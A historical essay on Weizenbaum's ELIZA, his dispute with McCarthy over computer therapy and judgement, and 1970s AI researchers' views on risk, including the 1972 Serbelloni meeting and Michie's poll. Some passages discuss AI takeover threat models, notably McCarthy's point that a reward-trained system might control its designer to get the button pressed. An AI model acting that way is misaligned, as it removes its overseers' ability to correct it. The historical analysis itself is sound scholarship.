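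Some sentences contain several keywords, so Weizenbaum ranked the keywords. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody". A reply based on "I" would be the dull "You say you know everybody laughed at you". He ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who use the word usually have somebody particular in mind, and the program asks who it is. When it finds no keyword, it prints a stock phrase or goes back to something the user said earlier. In the conversation he published, a woman types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there, which she had mentioned near the beginning. The program had found no keyword and used a sentence it had saved, though the reply looks like insight.

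The keywords and rules formed a script separate from the program, so users could write new scripts. The best-known script, DOCTOR, produced replies roughly like those of psychotherapists of Carl Rogers's school, who often reflected patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum noted that patients make this assumption themselves and that it helps them feel heard and understood.

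### What users did with it

Weizenbaum hoped that once his 1966 paper showed people the rules behind ELIZA, they would see the program as a curiosity rather than as intelligent. But as he later recalled in his book, his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested recording people's conversations with the program so that he could study them, they accused him of wanting to spy on their intimate thoughts. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture summary, he was also shocked that some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language, and that some therapists suggested automating their work.

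The ELIZA effect, as it is now called, is the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its replies resemble a person's. Weizenbaum wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Uenuma, 2026, *Smithsonian Magazine*).

His stories do not quite show this, because a person who wants privacy while typing to a machine may believe that it understands her, or may simply not want her employer to read what she types. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, asked in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them knew that they were at best talking to themselves and found it useful anyway. He considered the available answers speculative and anecdotal. The stories are good evidence for a weaker claim, that people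 will confide in a program even if they know how little there is to it. Weizenbaum had wrongly expected that an explanation would prevent this.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who worked at Stanford, saw a use for Weizenbaum's program. In 1966 he, James Watt and John Gilbert described a similar program in "A Computer Method of Psychotherapy". They did not think it was ready for patients, but if it could be made to work, they thought hospitals short of therapists could use it, and a single time-shared computer might handle several hundred patients an hour. Human therapists would help design and run the system, and would no longer have to treat patients one at a time. Weizenbaum was appalled. He regarded his program as a parody of one interviewing technique, and he wondered what psychiatrists thought they were doing with their patients if they took it for the beginnings of a treatment.

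### Judgement and calculation

Weizenbaum published his response in 1976 as *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, described it in a review with the same title as Lederberg's as a book about the immorality of using computers for tasks that only humans ought to do (Buchanan 1976). He thought that even readers who already understood computers could use the challenge to sharpen their moral criteria.

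Weizenbaum conceded, as Hubert Dreyfus would not have, that he could see no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer might in principle become. But he thought that what people understand depends on how they came to know the world. They begin as helpless infants, need other people, fall ill and know that they will die. A computer would acquire its knowledge through different experiences, so he concluded that its intelligence must always be alien to human intelligence in some human affairs. On this view, a machine could be better at chemistry than any chemist and still not understand grief.

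He connected this with the difference between calculation and judgement. Calculation means reaching a result by following explicit rules. Judgement includes deciding what matters in a case and whether the rules fit it, and it draws on values the person judging has lived by. McCarthy had once asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and had answered that there was nothing. If two people had each stolen the same sum, a program could compare thousands of past sentences and recommend six months for both. A judge who learned that one of them stole to feed a child would have to decide whether that should count, and how to weigh mercy against equal treatment.

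McCarthy could reply that somebody can tell the computer about the child and about mercy. Weizenbaum argued that even then the machine should not be given the task. He granted that computers could produce judicial decisions and psychiatric diagnoses, some of which might be correct, but he thought they would rest on grounds that no human being should accept.

Weizenbaum objected that a machine that does not understand human affairs may decide badly, which people can test for. He also objected to giving some tasks even to machines that decide well. He called obscene any project to substitute a computer for a human function that involves respect, understanding and love between people, and he included computer psychotherapy. He also opposed projects with side effects that nobody could fully foresee or reverse. His example was research on speech recognition, which the Defense Department was paying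 for and which he expected governments to use for eavesdropping.

Both came from his complaint about what he called, following the German philosopher Max Horkheimer, instrumental reason, the search for the best means to an end without asking whether the end is good. University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises a story from the book about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of land mines instead. They had judged the bombing wrong, but offered the government only a calculation about how to replace it.

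### McCarthy's review and Weizenbaum's answer

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, drafted a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book in March 1976 and later published it as "An Unreasonable Book". In the draft, McCarthy (1976) wrote that Weizenbaum was using computer science to support Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul in their belief that the scientific view of the world is morally wrong. He complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He thought the book's objection to analysing living things into parts would rule out medicine and experimental biology if taken literally, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it that way.

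In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied on 16 April to the five main points that McCarthy had found in the book. He denied having said that computers could not reason as powerfully as people, and cited the page where he had refused to set a bound. He agreed that there were tasks computers should not do. He thought science gave people an impoverished view of life, rather than a wrong one, if they took it as the only legitimate view, and he said the same of religion and political dogma. Accused of considering certain people bad, he replied that he would use the word for very few, such as Hitler and Himmler. He thought some of his colleagues in AI were often wrong and sometimes irresponsible when they addressed the public.

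Weizenbaum gave the most attention to science as a source of knowledge. He asked how reliable McCarthy's knowledge was that his children were biologically his, and whether he had got it from science. He also asked how many of the truly important things McCarthy had done in his adult life were based mainly on scientific findings.

McCarthy responded two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, admitting that Weizenbaum had caught him in a misstatement. He now held that science was the main reliable source of general knowledge, including about human behaviour. He added that science is slow, that in some areas its theories may be worse than unguided common sense, and that he was still not satisfied with this formulation. Weizenbaum's examples do not refute the revised claim, because who fathered a particular child is not general knowledge. But McCarthy also conceded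 most of what Weizenbaum needed, since judges and therapists deal with particular people, about whom general knowledge may reveal little.

McCarthy replied more directly to the claim that machines must remain alien. He pointed out that deaf-blind people have very different experiences from everybody else, yet develop surprisingly similar views of the world. This is a good argument against the idea that understanding requires a full set of human senses. But Weizenbaum's claim was about living a human life, and deaf-blind people do live one, with parents, suffering and attachments. A better test would be a system that shared people's language but not their lives. Today's chatbots come close to this, and they discuss bereavement far more sensibly than Weizenbaum would have expected. They are trained largely on what people have written, so they have taken in human experience second-hand, a possibility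 neither man considered in this exchange.

McCarthy also feared that calling research obscene would give somebody the power to forbid it. He asked for a definition of obscenity so that "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of avoiding it. His objection had merit because Weizenbaum relied on the disgust he thought any civilised person should feel, and civilised people disagree about what is disgusting. Weizenbaum said he wanted people to discuss dangerous views rather than suppress them, but he offered no procedure for deciding which projects to refuse.

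Much of the exchange was less enlightening. McCarthy had called the book's politics "new left" and linked it to quarrels over academic appointments at MIT. Weizenbaum called the suggestion about appointments indecent and put "Defense" in quotation marks whenever he mentioned the Defense Department. McCarthy agreed to drop the sentence about the new left unless he could make it clearer, and offered to stop defending the department if Weizenbaum would stop attacking it. He asked whether Weizenbaum really believed that the clock had impoverished human experience, arguing that programmers ate more spontaneously than people had before clocks existed. Weizenbaum had ended his letter by saying it was no wonder they talked past one another. Ten years later McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, was still referring people to his review.

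### Two calmer readers

Benjamin Kuipers, a researcher in MIT's AI Lab who had attended a short seminar with Weizenbaum, liked McCarthy's review but thought the book made good points beneath what he called harsh and sometimes shrill accusations. In March 1976 he sent McCarthy a list of the good points. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) agreed that a science captures only one aspect of what it studies, and that nobody can derive a value judgement from descriptions alone. He called it a matter of personal faith whether some aspects of the world will always escape science.

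He also restated the argument about alien intelligence as a technical judgement rather than a moral one. An enormous cultural gulf would separate an intelligent computer from people, and social scientists can say how much common culture a psychiatrist needs to share with a patient, or a judge with a defendant. The computer would therefore be unsuitable for these jobs. This version of the argument is much easier to defend, but it becomes weaker if the gulf narrows, whereas Weizenbaum wanted an objection that would hold however good the machines became.

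Weizenbaum worried that programmers with no understanding of theory might produce intelligent programs that taught people nothing about themselves. Kuipers rejected this worry because he thought it exceedingly unlikely that anyone could solve such hard problems without a deep theory. Lederberg expected that people would have to let complex programs grow from simpler ones, since nobody could write them out in detail, and that these programs might solve problems without giving anyone an explanation. He therefore wanted people to trust such a program only after experience had shown that it worked, not because its designers had been clever. Modern systems trained on data fit Lederberg's description well, so he was closer to the truth than Kuipers.

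Kuipers was firmer about responsibility than either of the main opponents. He wrote that computers can act in ways nobody anticipated, but that some human being must be responsible for whatever a machine does until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. He thought it especially important to tell the public this.

Lederberg had written his review for the *New York Times Book Review*, and told McCarthy in a letter of 19 March 1976 that he had just sent it off. As far as he knew, it was never printed. He dismissed much of the book as repeated statements of faith, but found one argument persuasive. He agreed that human compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human and of "having shared love". He thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would ever have that experience, and concluded that many kinds of work would remain uniquely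 human.

He did not accept Weizenbaum's warning, which was influenced by the experience of Nazi Germany, that seeing people as machines would lead to treating them as machines. The worst tyrannies he knew of, including Nazism, had firmly believed in a special life force and thought that one people had more of it than others. He also doubted that anyone could tell in advance which inventions were dangerous. Speech recognition might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but it might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words.

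### Would anything be wrong with a cure?

McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and he asked what patients lost by it. Surgeons, he wrote, have to distance themselves from their patients in order to cut into them, and after many years some see everyone as an object, including, most importantly, themselves. He feared that therapy by computer would necessarily lead patients to see themselves as objects too, and he could not call that a cure in any reasonable sense.

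McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. Neither he nor Weizenbaum would accept a treatment that removed the symptoms but damaged the person. McCarthy thought of such damage as a side effect, and assumed that anyone trying out a computer therapist would take the usual medical precautions in testing for it. Weizenbaum was sure of the damage in advance, though he had no study of patients to support him. Researchers could find out whether patients came to regard themselves as objects by following them for some years and comparing them with the patients of human therapists.

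Weizenbaum also feared a harm that a trial of this kind would miss. He believed that computer psychotherapy would change how people think of human beings, and that this change would be "prohibitively costly to human culture". A trial compares treated and untreated patients who live in the same society. If machine therapists changed what everybody expected from therapy or friendship, both groups would change together and the trial would not detect it. He could therefore accept an excellent trial result and still object. But he presented his view as a belief that others might not share, and he did not say what would count as evidence for it.

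If neither kind of harm occurs, the only remaining objection is the claim in Weizenbaum's book that therapy requires respect and understanding from another person, which a machine can only imitate. Similarly, a letter of condolence written by a program may comfort a widow as much as a friend's would, until she learns where it came from. This argument is a strong reason not to deceive patients, but it is less persuasive if they know they are talking to a machine and want to continue. Lederberg pointed out that patients in psychotherapy do most of the work themselves, and he compared the machine's part to that of a book, which people use if it helps them even though it cannot care about them.

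Whether a machine should do a therapist's work also depends on what the patient would have otherwise. Weizenbaum compared the machine with a good human therapist, whereas Colby had been thinking of hospitals that had too few therapists. A patient who would never see a therapist does not lose a human relationship by using a program. Weizenbaum's objection is therefore strongest where an institution would use machines to replace staff, or as an excuse not to hire any. Lederberg, who was also sceptical of computer therapy, wanted to know whether its benefits could be shown and whether they justified the expense.

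The disagreement in 1976 was narrower than the language suggests. McCarthy had no particular program to defend. He thought that work on a computer psychotherapist was premature until people understood mental processes better, but he objected to the idea that such work was wrong in itself.

### The robot that listens

The argument resumed in 1983, when Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems at Stanford, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They described a Japanese plan to build computers that would reason and understand speech, and urged the United States to respond with a programme on the scale of the Moon landing. Weizenbaum reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books on 27 October. He predicted that the Japanese would build some remarkable hardware but nothing radically ahead of American designs.

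Weizenbaum was more interested in the uses that Feigenbaum and McCorduck imagined. One was a geriatric robot that would bathe and feed old people and, best of all in their view, listen to them. It would ask to hear the same stories again and never get bored. Weizenbaum described this as a machine programmed to lie systematically to the old. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also cited English studies in which many patients were more comfortable and candid with a computer terminal than with a doctor, as the patients in Margaret Boden's example of the ulcer program had been. Weizenbaum did not dispute the finding, but he asked why doctors and teachers compared poorly with computers. He thought that people should find and correct the cause before bringing in machines.

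This is a better argument than the one about lobotomy, because it does not assume that the patient is harmed in some hidden way. If patients are candid with a terminal because doctors seem to disapprove of them, using the terminal gets the answers but does not change how the doctors treat patients. The argument's weakness is that reforming doctors may be slow or may fail, and patients need treatment in the meantime.

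Weizenbaum also attacked the claim that computers produce information. He wrote that when a computer adds 2 and 5 to get 7, nobody can work out from the 7 which numbers went in, so the operation loses information. It does, but a person who did not know the sum still learns something, just as mathematicians learn something from proving a theorem that was implicit in the axioms. His other complaints were about the military, which he expected to be the main user of the research. He told students in AI laboratories to be clear about what their work was for.

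In a letter published on 8 December, Feigenbaum and McCorduck called Weizenbaum the Torquemada of computing, after the Spanish inquisitor, and said that the geriatric robot had obviously been a "sendup". Weizenbaum had opened his review by showing that changing a few words turned one of their sentences about the computer into a Nazi slogan. They suggested putting "reading and writing" into the passages he quoted, since much of the world's wickedness also depends on the written word. This was a fair answer, because swapping words could make almost any enthusiasm look sinister. But they did not answer his charge that they had cited a nonexistent argument by John von Neumann, or his question about doctors and teachers.

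Weizenbaum replied that engineers could and would build even the machines Feigenbaum and McCorduck had invented as a joke, and that the robot fitted naturally into the world the rest of their book described. He was right about this. Companies now sell chatbots as companions, and people have sued over harm they say chatbots caused.

### Later judgements of the book

Admirers have often treated Weizenbaum as a lone prophet whom his profession ignored. More recently, historians have used his correspondence with Mumford to place him among the other critics of technology of his time. McCarthy had already placed him there, as a criticism, in the first sentence of his draft. The comparison makes Weizenbaum less original as a critic of modern society, but he added the experience of having written ELIZA, which Mumford could not have had.

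*Schlecht gealtert* ("aged badly"), by the Zurich historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), is the harshest of the recent assessments. Sarasin points out that by the 1970s complaints about machines and alienation were close to common sense, and that one such book had been a *New York Times* bestseller in 1970. He finds Weizenbaum's account of ELIZA contradictory. If the program understands nothing and owes everything to its programmer, then human reason is powerful and the computer is not, yet Weizenbaum concluded the opposite. Sarasin also thinks Weizenbaum's surprise at the users was slightly feigned, since he had designed the program to imitate a therapist and knew that it carried the authority of a professor at a famous university.

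The contradiction is less serious than Sarasin suggests. A program that can do very little can still affect people through what they believe about it, and Sarasin himself describes its power in this way. But he is right that Weizenbaum offered no proof that users were deluded. He is also right that Weizenbaum left out personal computing and wrote about "the computer" as a large machine that belonged to an institution. At the same time, Alan Kay was planning a portable computer for children at a Xerox research centre in California, and he and Adele Goldberg tried out simple ways of using computers with 250 children. The Apple II went on sale in 1977. Readers of Weizenbaum's book would not have guessed that people might soon own computers and use them to draw, write and play.

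Sarasin also recalls a review by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who thought the dangers lay in the world's power structures and not in the technology, so appeals to scientists' consciences distracted people from what mattered. This is a serious objection to a book that asks individual researchers to refuse certain work, because if one laboratory declines, the same sponsor can pay another. Weizenbaum did write about power, and thought computers had strengthened those who already held it, but his remedy was mostly moral.

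The chapters about ELIZA have lasted better than the rest of Weizenbaum's book. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* returns to the book because of ChatGPT, after OpenAI's head of safety described having a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with it by voice. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, James Gleick discusses the biologist Richard Dawkins, who showed Anthropic's Claude part of his own writing in 2026 and was so impressed by the response that he told Claude it was conscious. Gleick treats this as a seduction, much as Weizenbaum would have done. However, anyone could read ELIZA's script and see that "hate" meant nothing to it, whereas nobody can yet read a modern system that way. A critic who says Dawkins is mistaken therefore needs a different argument from the one that worked for ELIZA.

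Lucy Suchman (2026) argues in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* that people in conversation work out together what they mean, in an open world they share, and that no one can reduce this ability to digital input. She thinks this difference between people and machines has persisted through every change of technique since ELIZA. She wants to make the machines less mysterious and to draw attention to the people and economic interests responsible for what the machines do.

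*Inventing ELIZA* (2026), by Ciston, Berry and colleagues, publishes the program's original source code, which researchers had rediscovered in the archives, along with scripts that had been missing for decades. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) describe ELIZA as a sophisticated platform and not just an imitation of a therapist. *Reading ELIZA* reports that there were at least five quite different major versions, that people used the program to teach poetry and mathematics, and that a user could edit a script in the middle of a conversation. The therapist's replies were still mechanical, but these findings suggest that Weizenbaum had wanted people to write and change their own scripts. That would put them in a very different position from patients who confide in a machine they cannot alter.

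*The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966*, an MIT News summary of a *Los Angeles Times* column by Michael Hiltzik, credits Murray with a new book on Weizenbaum, which is probably this one. Hiltzik thinks Weizenbaum's alarm matters more now than Weizenbaum could have imagined, because the technological elite is far more powerful than in his day and more determined to use the technology for its own commercial interests.

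## How AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s judged the dangers

In June 1972, some AI researchers spent five days in Italy discussing what their work might do to humanity. Joseph Weizenbaum, whose book appeared four years later, accused his colleagues in AI of failing to ask that question. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from the archives of its organiser and its funder. She argues that historians have exaggerated the contrast between a lone dissenter and a united, defensive profession. The participants listed many dangers that still worry people today, but concluded that it was too early to do much about them.

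In 1963 Claude Shannon, one of the proposers of the Dartmouth project, considered what people should do if machines became cleverer than they were and started to take over. Judging by the machines of the time, he thought this problem was a long way off, if it ever arose. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, contrasts Shannon's caution with a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The article quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, and one of genius level a few months later. Minsky denied having said this, and the article is unreliable in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot crossing crevices on the Moon, though the real robot could hardly get down a straight corridor. Letters and questionnaires from the period are better evidence of what researchers believed.

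### Gregory's essay

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh University, organised the meeting. He had been a codebreaker with I. J. Good during the war and later a geneticist. He had written nothing substantial about the social effects of AI, so he sent the Rockefeller Foundation a 1971 essay by Richard Gregory to support his request for money. Gregory, an experimental psychologist, had helped Michie found the Edinburgh department and had since moved to Bristol.

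Gregory, as Powell summarises him, pointed out that nobody agreed on what intelligence was, and that the social effects of intelligent machines would depend on what kind of intelligence the machines had. He also drew a lesson from the history of engineering. Horse-drawn buses had led to poor housing in valleys that were difficult to drain, where residents fell ill, and studying the buses themselves would not have revealed this danger.

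Gregory thought the most important questions were about responsibility. His main example was a machine judge, which Weizenbaum later discussed too. He argued that nobody could decide whether to have one by measuring its results, because the important consequences were moral. If a machine wrongly convicted two people in every hundred and human judges wrongly convicted four, the machine would make fewer errors, but nobody could work out from those figures who should answer to the two. Gregory wanted machine intelligence to remain substantially different from human intelligence because he thought this would avoid the worst effects on society.

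### McCarthy's letter

On 21 April 1972 John McCarthy wrote to Michie, who had invited him to speak, with an outline of his talk. McCarthy thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way. He said nobody knew how long this would take, because researchers still had to make some fundamental discoveries and had probably not even identified the main problems. It might take five years or five hundred. McCarthy became known for this estimate, and the letter is five years older than the earliest version Muehlhauser found. In that version, from 1977, McCarthy said the field needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first.

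He did not expect people and robots to live as equal partners, as they do in some science fiction, because he thought a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent as soon as the next generation of computers arrived. He also doubted that robots would want freedom or power, since human motives are complicated and programmers would have to copy them deliberately. He thought it would be easier, and better, to write programs that tell people how to reach a goal within certain constraints.

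This argument improves on Arthur Samuel's reply to Norbert Wiener by explaining why nobody would have a good reason to give a machine a will of its own. But it does not address Wiener's example of the bottle factory, whose owner left out a constraint.

McCarthy raised a stronger objection in his own letter, where he wrote that a lot depended on how people achieved AI. He favoured understanding intelligence first and then writing programs based on that knowledge, which he thought was the approach most likely to succeed. He thought a system that instead improved itself in ways people did not understand might be dangerous without precautions. If its designer rewarded it by pressing a button, it might be easier for the machine to control the designer than to satisfy his whims.

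This machine tries to control its designer because that is an efficient way to get the button pressed, even though nobody programmed it to seek power and it has no human motives. McCarthy's reason for not worrying about power therefore applies only to machines built by the method he preferred. He thought work on the other method was too primitive to be dangerous, which was true in 1972. But modern systems often learn from rewards, so they have more in common with the approach he warned about than with the one he expected to prevail.

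McCarthy thought that policy on machines of human level or better could wait, because he expected people who understood intelligence well enough to produce it to know much more about the effects of different policies. One of the first things to ask an intelligent machine, he thought, would be which policy to adopt. Good's hope that an ultraintelligent machine would explain how to control it has the same difficulty. Waiting also fits badly with McCarthy's own estimate of when such a machine might arrive. If it may arrive in five years and safeguards take ten to develop, people who wait until they understand intelligence may start too late. Waiting would have been much easier to justify if he had confidently forecast five hundred years.

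He rejected the suggestion that scientists should refuse help from AI, as mountaineers refuse to reach a summit by helicopter. He thought humanity had too many urgent problems for that. To him, the largest unknown was how AI would affect people's motivation. He expected the simpler AI that was already possible to matter less to society than computer consoles in people's homes, and for several decades he was right. He ended by doubting whether the meeting would be useful, since the participants might only waste each other's time.

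### Five days at Villa Serbelloni

Powell found that McCarthy went anyway, as an expert speaker, although Margaret Boden later wrote that he had refused. The meeting took place from 11 to 15 June at Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como. The ten participants were McCarthy, Michie, Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. Balfour, the "lay assessor", was the only one with no background in machine intelligence.

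Michie gave the conference participants Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine and a 1972 article by Weizenbaum to read, but not Wiener's warnings or Lewis Mumford's books. Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended, and he insisted that she was a full member of the conference. The villa's director, William Olson, grouped her with the participants' wives, and she does not appear in Green's outline of the discussions. Olson thought that the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

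According to Green's outline, the group feared that people might lose their freedom by transferring decisions to machines, or lose control because they could not understand complex systems. Machine intelligence might also help political megalomaniacs, or allow a democracy to become tyrannical by giving it better ways to detect, persuade and coerce people. The group worried about cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence too. They could not agree whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent systems in "mixed societies".

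Their most developed example was the running of a city. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article for *Nature*, Michie (1973) explained how the danger could arise gradually. Computer networks would come to manage electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banking and hospitals because engineers kept extending and connecting ordinary systems. Later the networks would probably gain the ability to plan and make decisions, which researchers would have developed for robots in space or under the sea. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. This could happen without superhuman machines, machines with desires, or an official decision to hand over the city. Samuel Butler had imagined much the same gradual loss of control to machines in *Erewhon*.

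The group wanted procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and, eventually, programs that would teach people how to use intelligent systems. To guard against megalomaniacs, it considered state control of access to large databases and monitoring at critical points in society. Auditing was a sensible proposal, and governments and companies now put considerable effort into it. Programs that explain other programs are also useful, but someone has to check their explanations. State control of databases is the weakest of these remedies because a megalomaniac could control the state, and the group had listed democratic tyranny as a danger.

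None of the proposals would have stopped or slowed any AI research, and several called for more of it. This fit the benefits the group expected. It thought intelligent factories might make single items to order, as craftsmen did before factories made everything uniform. Computers would help artists, composers and mathematicians, and teach older people new skills. An ordinary hobbyist might publish his own writing, which is now routine, or build his own house.

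At the end they all signed a short conclusion. In it they recognised that developments in computing and automation would have increasingly important social consequences, but they committed nobody to any action and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

### Funding and the Lighthill report

Powell argues that people who could name so many risks were disingenuous when they claimed it was too early to speculate. She says they had two other motives for delay, money and their faith that AI would solve the problems it caused. That faith is plain in McCarthy's letter.

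In Britain the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess research on AI. He submitted his report in 1972, and the council published it in 1973. Lighthill recommended moving funds from building robots to industrial and biomedical applications, and was especially critical of Michie's work. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government relied on the report when it ended support for AI at all but two universities. Michie knew before the meeting that his funds were in danger. In April 1971 he had planned to call it a conference on the "social responsibility" of researchers, and had described its subject only in terms of threats, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own minds. By June 1972 the wording in the title had changed to "social implications", and the programme included benefits.

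The timing supports Powell's suggestion about Michie, though she presents it only as a possible influence. It explains McCarthy less convincingly, since he worked in California and had held similar views about the distant future for years. Protecting his funding may not have been Michie's only motive either, because he could have dropped the subject after the meeting. Instead he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little interest. He tried to arrange a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and failed each time for lack of money and participants. He invited a historian, Michael Hurst, and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, and he drew up a course for Edinburgh students that covered social implications.

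Lighthill also put AI researchers in an awkward position, because they had to persuade him that their machines would soon be useful while telling worried people that powerful machines were a long way off. The two claims are compatible, since a robot could be useful for assembling pumps without being able to run a country. But a researcher defending his laboratory had good reason to emphasise progress when talking to Lighthill and difficulty when reassuring the worried. Michie, Gregory and McCarthy debated Lighthill on television in 1973 about whether AI was worth funding.

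### The poll of 1972

At the villa Michie handed out two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked when computers would reach roughly adult human intelligence and when the research would have a significant industrial spin-off, with answers on a scale from five to fifty years. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would be enhanced, be unaffected or atrophy, and how great the risk was of an ultimate "takeover" by machines. He published results from a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field.

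Their estimates were cautious by the standards of the time. According to Muehlhauser, who used a clearer table published in 1973, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent after more than 50 (the figures are rounded). Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer of 50 years was longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was mostly 30 to 40 years. This counts against the common belief that AI researchers always expected success within about 20 years, though the respondents had already seen many of the early promises fail. She also notes that there seem to have been only five possible answers, so someone who thought it would take 35 years may have chosen 50. Fifty years from 1972 was 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the median now looks much better than the predictions that had made the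 field notorious.

Michie reported that about half of those who answered the question about takeover by machines called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most of those polled also thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human culture. Some people must have held, or nearly held, both the view that the risk was at least substantial and the view that culture would benefit. These views are not necessarily inconsistent, since they may have expected a long period of benefits first, or thought that machines could take over without making life worse.

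Nearly half of those who answered saw more than a negligible risk in their own field, but it is hard to know how much weight to give this result. Michie did not say how he had chosen the 67 or how many of them answered this question. If all 67 did, about 33 saw such a risk, and if only 20 did, about ten. He gave no probabilities either, so "substantial" might have meant 5 per cent to one person and 50 per cent to another. "Ultimate" sets no date, so someone who expected a takeover in a thousand years could have given the same answer as someone who expected it by 1990. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page by a group that studies forecasts about AI, says it is unclear whether Michie conducted the poll himself. Powell identifies it as the questionnaire Michie had used at the villa, so he probably did.

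The poll shows that AI researchers in 1972 were familiar with the possibility of an AI takeover, and that a good number of them rated it substantial when answering anonymously on a three-point scale. It doesn't show how worried they were, and hardly any of them published warnings.

### The Delphi study of 1973

In October 1972 the SIGART Newsletter (1972), which went to members of an American society for AI researchers, announced a planned questionnaire about future achievements in AI and their consequences. The San Francisco Bay Area chapters of that society, the World Future Society and an engineering society for systems and cybernetics would work on it together. Such forecasts were uncertain. The same issue reported Good's belief that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within five years of a program that could beat the world chess champion. The best program then had a chess rating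 of about 1500, compared with 2824 for Bobby Fischer. A computer beat the champion in 1997, but no ultraintelligent machine had appeared by 2002.

The questionnaire used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation had invented for long-term forecasting. In this method, organisers question a panel of experts separately, show them a summary of everyone's answers and let them revise their own. This prevents the most eminent expert from deciding the result, but it does not correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

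*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reports a study carried out at Lockheed's research laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute. The researchers divided AI into areas and imagined products that progress in each might produce. They then asked AI experts when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale, and how possible and desirable its various applications and effects were. They started from the view that machines were still far from human intelligence. The dangers they had in mind came from computers that were less intelligent than people but increasingly influential.

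The products in the study included systems for identifying people, machine translation, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, robot tutors and household robots. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, the law firm Aird & Berlis' article about the study, lists the products the study considered potentially dangerous to society: automated systems for answering enquiries, monitoring and identification, mobile robots, "cybernetic" animals and people, computer psychiatry, robot tutors and household robots. The list does not include machines that escape human control. Monitoring and identification are worrying mainly because of what a government or an employer could do with them, and they would be more dangerous if they worked well. The study recommended careful planning for safety, privacy and ethics.

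This approach makes it easier to discuss remedies, because people can regulate a monitoring system long before anyone knows how to build a mind. But it is less likely to reveal the kind of danger Gregory had described. A panel that considers products one at a time tends to miss the effects of using several together, such as the dependent city the Serbelloni group had imagined. The experts' opinions about what was desirable also deserve less deference than their technical forecasts, since knowing how to build a robot tutor does not make someone an authority on what children need.

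The study, presented at the 1973 international conference on AI, reported a strong mood of optimism. Michie chose it as the preparatory reading for his planned course. The conference held three sessions on the field's funding, applications and impact. Rob Kling welcomed this as a "timely burst of attention" in *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973).

### Expert systems and the fear of disappointment

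Researchers discussed takeover by machines much less once expert systems became a business. A program called R1 helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development. Published forecasts of human-level machines almost disappeared in this period. Muehlhauser notes only three between 1971 and 1992 in the collection he examined.

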